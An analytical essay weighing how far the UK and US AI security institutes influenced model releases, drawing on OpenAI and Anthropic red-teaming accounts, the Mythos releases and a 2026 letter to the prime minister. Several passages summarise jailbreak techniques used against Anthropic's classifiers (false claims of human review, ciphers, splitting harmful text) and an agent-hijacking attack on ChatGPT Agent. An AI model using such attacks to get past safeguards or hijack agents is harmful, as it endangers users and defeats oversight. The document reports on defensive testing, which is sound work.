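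The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to further train its classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful content. One group of flaws let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI made several changes to fix them.

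This is good evidence of influence at level 2. The retesting is the evidence for level 3. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. The institute also thought that a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques, and that anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they finished. OpenAI had switched off its bans for the institute's testers. This evidence would be better if it came in the institute's own words, with the number of hours its staff needed for a successful attack in May and in August.

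The dates suggest some influence before release. The repeated rounds began about two months before ChatGPT Agent launched, so OpenAI almost certainly made some of the fixes by then, and it had a few more weeks before GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't describe any delay to either product.

It is less clear how much of this would have happened without the institute. OpenAI also ran three other test campaigns, with more than 5,000 hours of work, and used other outside testers. OpenAI acknowledges that the institute's special access exposed some failures that ordinary attackers would have struggled to find. Its other testers could have missed those flaws too, which would make the institute's contribution larger, but criminals might also have missed them, which would make the fixes less urgent.

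### Dozens of vulnerabilities, but how many fixes?

The British government has made a larger claim about the same work. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote as the institute's director that its tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". The review also claims, in the heading above that passage, that the institute "helped fix" critical ones. A few days earlier, the government had announced that Britain played a key role in fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems "before they are widely used".

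A flaw that the government describes as fixed before wide use may still have been present at release. For example, a company could launch a product to a few thousand customers, repair it a month later and then open it to everyone.

OpenAI's "more than a dozen" reports account for part of the total. The rest presumably came from Anthropic, whose post describes the flaws in more detail but gives no numbers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that both governments' testers attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the text, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another attack disguised a harmful conversation so well that Anthropic redesigned the whole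 safeguard system rather than block that one trick. The testers also used ciphers, split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, and built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

The redesign is the clearest example of level 3 in either post. But Anthropic doesn't say when it happened, and writes that the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment.

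| Source | Flaws found | Fixed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Beaumont | "Dozens", at two companies | No number |
| OpenAI | More than a dozen reports | No number; the fixes came during work that ran from May to August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Five types of attack | No number; testers found flaws before and after release |
| UK government | No number | No number; "before they are widely used" |

Some of the dozens were therefore very probably fixed before release, but nobody has published how many. The permanent secretary's statement in the DSIT accounts for 2025–26 gives no number either.

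The public evidence that anyone fixed the flaws comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives no list of its own and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same for the US centre. The two governments and the two companies appear to agree, but only the companies have published detailed accounts.

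The agreement is also less reassuring than usual because the companies and the institutes have much the same interests. The companies want customers to know that government experts helped secure their products, and the institutes want ministers to know that their work had results. Neither has much reason to mention a flaw that the company decided not to fix.

"Vulnerability" can also mean very different things. Beaumont's review mentions another exercise, with the security company Grey Swan, that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number probably counts individual successful attacks, many of which would exploit the same weakness, so adding it to the dozens would be meaningless.

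A proper count would give the number of separate flaws, how many the developer already knew about, and how many it fixed before release, fixed afterwards or left open. The institute could publish those totals, combined across companies, without helping attackers. Parliament may struggle to get them, though. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

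### The American case: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The US centre's best-documented success was finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system worked, and its staff found the flaws in July 2025 by attacking the finished product after its release.

The centre's staff at first thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using for that session and pose as the user on other websites where they had logged in. The staff used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

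The US institute told OpenAI about the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The institute's influence is easier to trace here than in the British case because the flaws were new to OpenAI, the fix matches the report exactly, and the one-day turnaround makes another cause unlikely. Somebody else might have found the same attack eventually, but it required expertise in both ordinary hacking and AI, and a criminal could have found it first.

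The case also shows technical skill at the centre weeks after its name lost the word "safety". But it isn't an example of influence on a release, because customers were already using the product. It belongs at level 2, for a released product. Finding the same flaws during early access would have been a much better test of the centre's influence, because OpenAI would then have had to fix them before launch, postpone the launch or knowingly release a product that attackers could hijack.

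The centre can claim some influence before release through its joint work with the UK institute at Anthropic. Anthropic refers only to "government red-teamers", so outsiders cannot tell which body's staff found the attack that led to the redesign. Both deserve some credit, but recording a full success for each would count the same result twice.

### Spring 2026: Mythos and GPT-5.5

The US centre faced a more serious challenge in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both could carry out large parts of a cyberattack on their own. IFP judged that the federal government was "largely unprepared", despite more than a year of warnings that such models were coming.

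According to IFP, the White House hastily formed a taskforce in the days after the releases, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the cybersecurity agency CISA still couldn't use Mythos.

The centre may not have tested the models in time, it may have tested them without clearly warning the agencies that needed to know, or those agencies may have been warned and failed to prepare. The centre did test both models at some point, but the test dates are not public.

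IFP's account best supports the second explanation. IFP says briefings for policymakers are infrequent, because there are too few experts to give them, and often "high-level and sanitized". But IFP was campaigning for a bigger budget for the centre, so it had a reason to point to a problem that money could fix. If senior officials had the warning and ignored it, hiring more testers wouldn't have helped. A briefing to CISA or the Treasury dated before April would distinguish between these explanations, and Congress could ask for one.

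The British government appears to have been better informed about Mythos. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Commons that the UK institute had engaged with Anthropic before the company deployed the model. "Engaged" could mean a full test or a few meetings, but the institute published its Mythos results less than two weeks after the launch, which suggests its staff had started early.

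None of this shows that either body influenced the release. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners through its own programme, Project Glasswing. That is a level 4 outcome, but there is no public evidence that a government test prompted it.

### The White House decides who may use new models

By July the White House had taken over part of that decision. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, under a scheme called Gold Eagle. CNBC based its report on two people familiar with the matter. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

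If the sources are right, the US government gained more power over releases in 2026 than either institute ever had. That power shouldn't count as the US centre's influence unless the centre's findings affected release decisions, and the public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

The centre's tests may have influenced officials' decisions, since officials needed some idea of what the models could do and the centre had its own results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But the president's June order had given other agencies the lead on hacking tests, and officials could also have relied on the developers' own results. It is also unclear who reviewed Mythos 5 for the government before Anthropic restricted it.

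The decision also had two parts. Officials first had to decide whether a model was too dangerous for general sale, and the centre's tests are directly relevant to that. They then had to choose which companies could have it, which depends on how well each company protects its systems and how badly it needs the model. Testing the model doesn't measure either of these, so the centre could have had a large influence on the first part and none on the second.

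Evidence that the centre's tests influenced a release decision would be a memo that cites its scores, testimony from an official who used them, or a restriction that changed soon after a new test. A member of Congress could ask for the test results that officials had when they approved the partner lists. If those results came from the National Security Agency or the companies, the centre had little influence on the most important release decisions of the year.

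### The letter to the prime minister

An institute can greatly affect government policy without changing any release decisions. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's two directors signed a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham had it published the next day and quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister.

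*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the directors believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

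This is very strong evidence that the institute's warnings reach the top of government. The prime minister read out its conclusion, including the uncertainty, in public. He also announced several measures, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He wants members of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the group in 2027, which would include independent checks on how developers manage risks. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

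It is unclear whether the letter caused those measures. It was dated a Sunday, and Burnham spoke the next day. Governments rarely design a cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign overnight, so the letter was probably part of a planned announcement. The institute could still have shaped the plan through earlier conversations, which the Prime Minister's Office mentions. Burnham could also have been influenced by his conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, or by a cyberattack that had forced the work and pensions department's services offline the week before.

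The Budget's extra £500 million is even weaker evidence of the letter's effect, because the government had already announced it. The money covers testing of advanced AI, defences against hackers, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office doesn't say how much will go to the institute.

So far, the letter has had no effect on releases. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, but he didn't make any launch conditional on a test. The passages Reuters quotes concern the direction of the whole field and don't identify a flaw for any single developer to fix. If a company later delays a model because an independent evaluation under the new standards went badly, it would be reasonable to attribute the delay partly to the letter.

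The institute may also have influenced policy abroad. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. Those similarities don't prove that the administration borrowed from Britain.

### Can voluntary testers matter if they can't block a release?

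Critics object that an institute without legal powers can only observe. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, which discusses the UK institute's findings on an earlier Anthropic model, argues that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and later versions would face long delays, while AI companies face neither. The Star reports that the UK institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and that both companies kept selling their models.

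The usual reply is that developers act on useful findings because they don't want their products to cause a disaster. The two cases from 2025 support this. OpenAI repaired one dangerous flaw within a day, and Anthropic rebuilt a safeguard system when it could have settled for a patch. Voluntary testing may also encourage openness. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes and internal reasoning that it might have kept from a regulator with the power to ban its products. (Drug regulators manage to demand extensive data and refuse approval as well, so a legal power to block releases need not end access.)

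Both arguments are right, but about different findings, which differ mostly in cost. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and the developer would bear a fifth of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers.

Expected cost to the developer: 0.01 × $1 billion × 0.2 = $2 million

Expected cost to everyone: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

A developer that cares only about money will pay $1 million for a software fix but won't accept a release delay that costs $5 million, even though the delay would leave society as a whole better off. Real developers have other motives, including their staff's fear of catastrophe, and a published warning can make a flaw harder to ignore. Still, this difference in cost is why voluntary testing works well for cheap repairs and is least reliable when the developer should delay release.

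The documented cases fit that pattern, since both companies describe repairs but neither describes postponing or cancelling a launch because of a government test. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims more, stating that the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it gives no example. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without a test from the UK institute, so a missing test does not necessarily prevent a release.

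A power to block releases would also have limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, and that serious incidents can happen whether or not a company has released a model. The group called checks before release necessary but insufficient, and wanted developers to report incidents as well.

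British ministers have kept to the voluntary system so far. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making testing compulsory, Narayan replied that the institute already evaluated models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His position had softened slightly by August 2026, when he defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).
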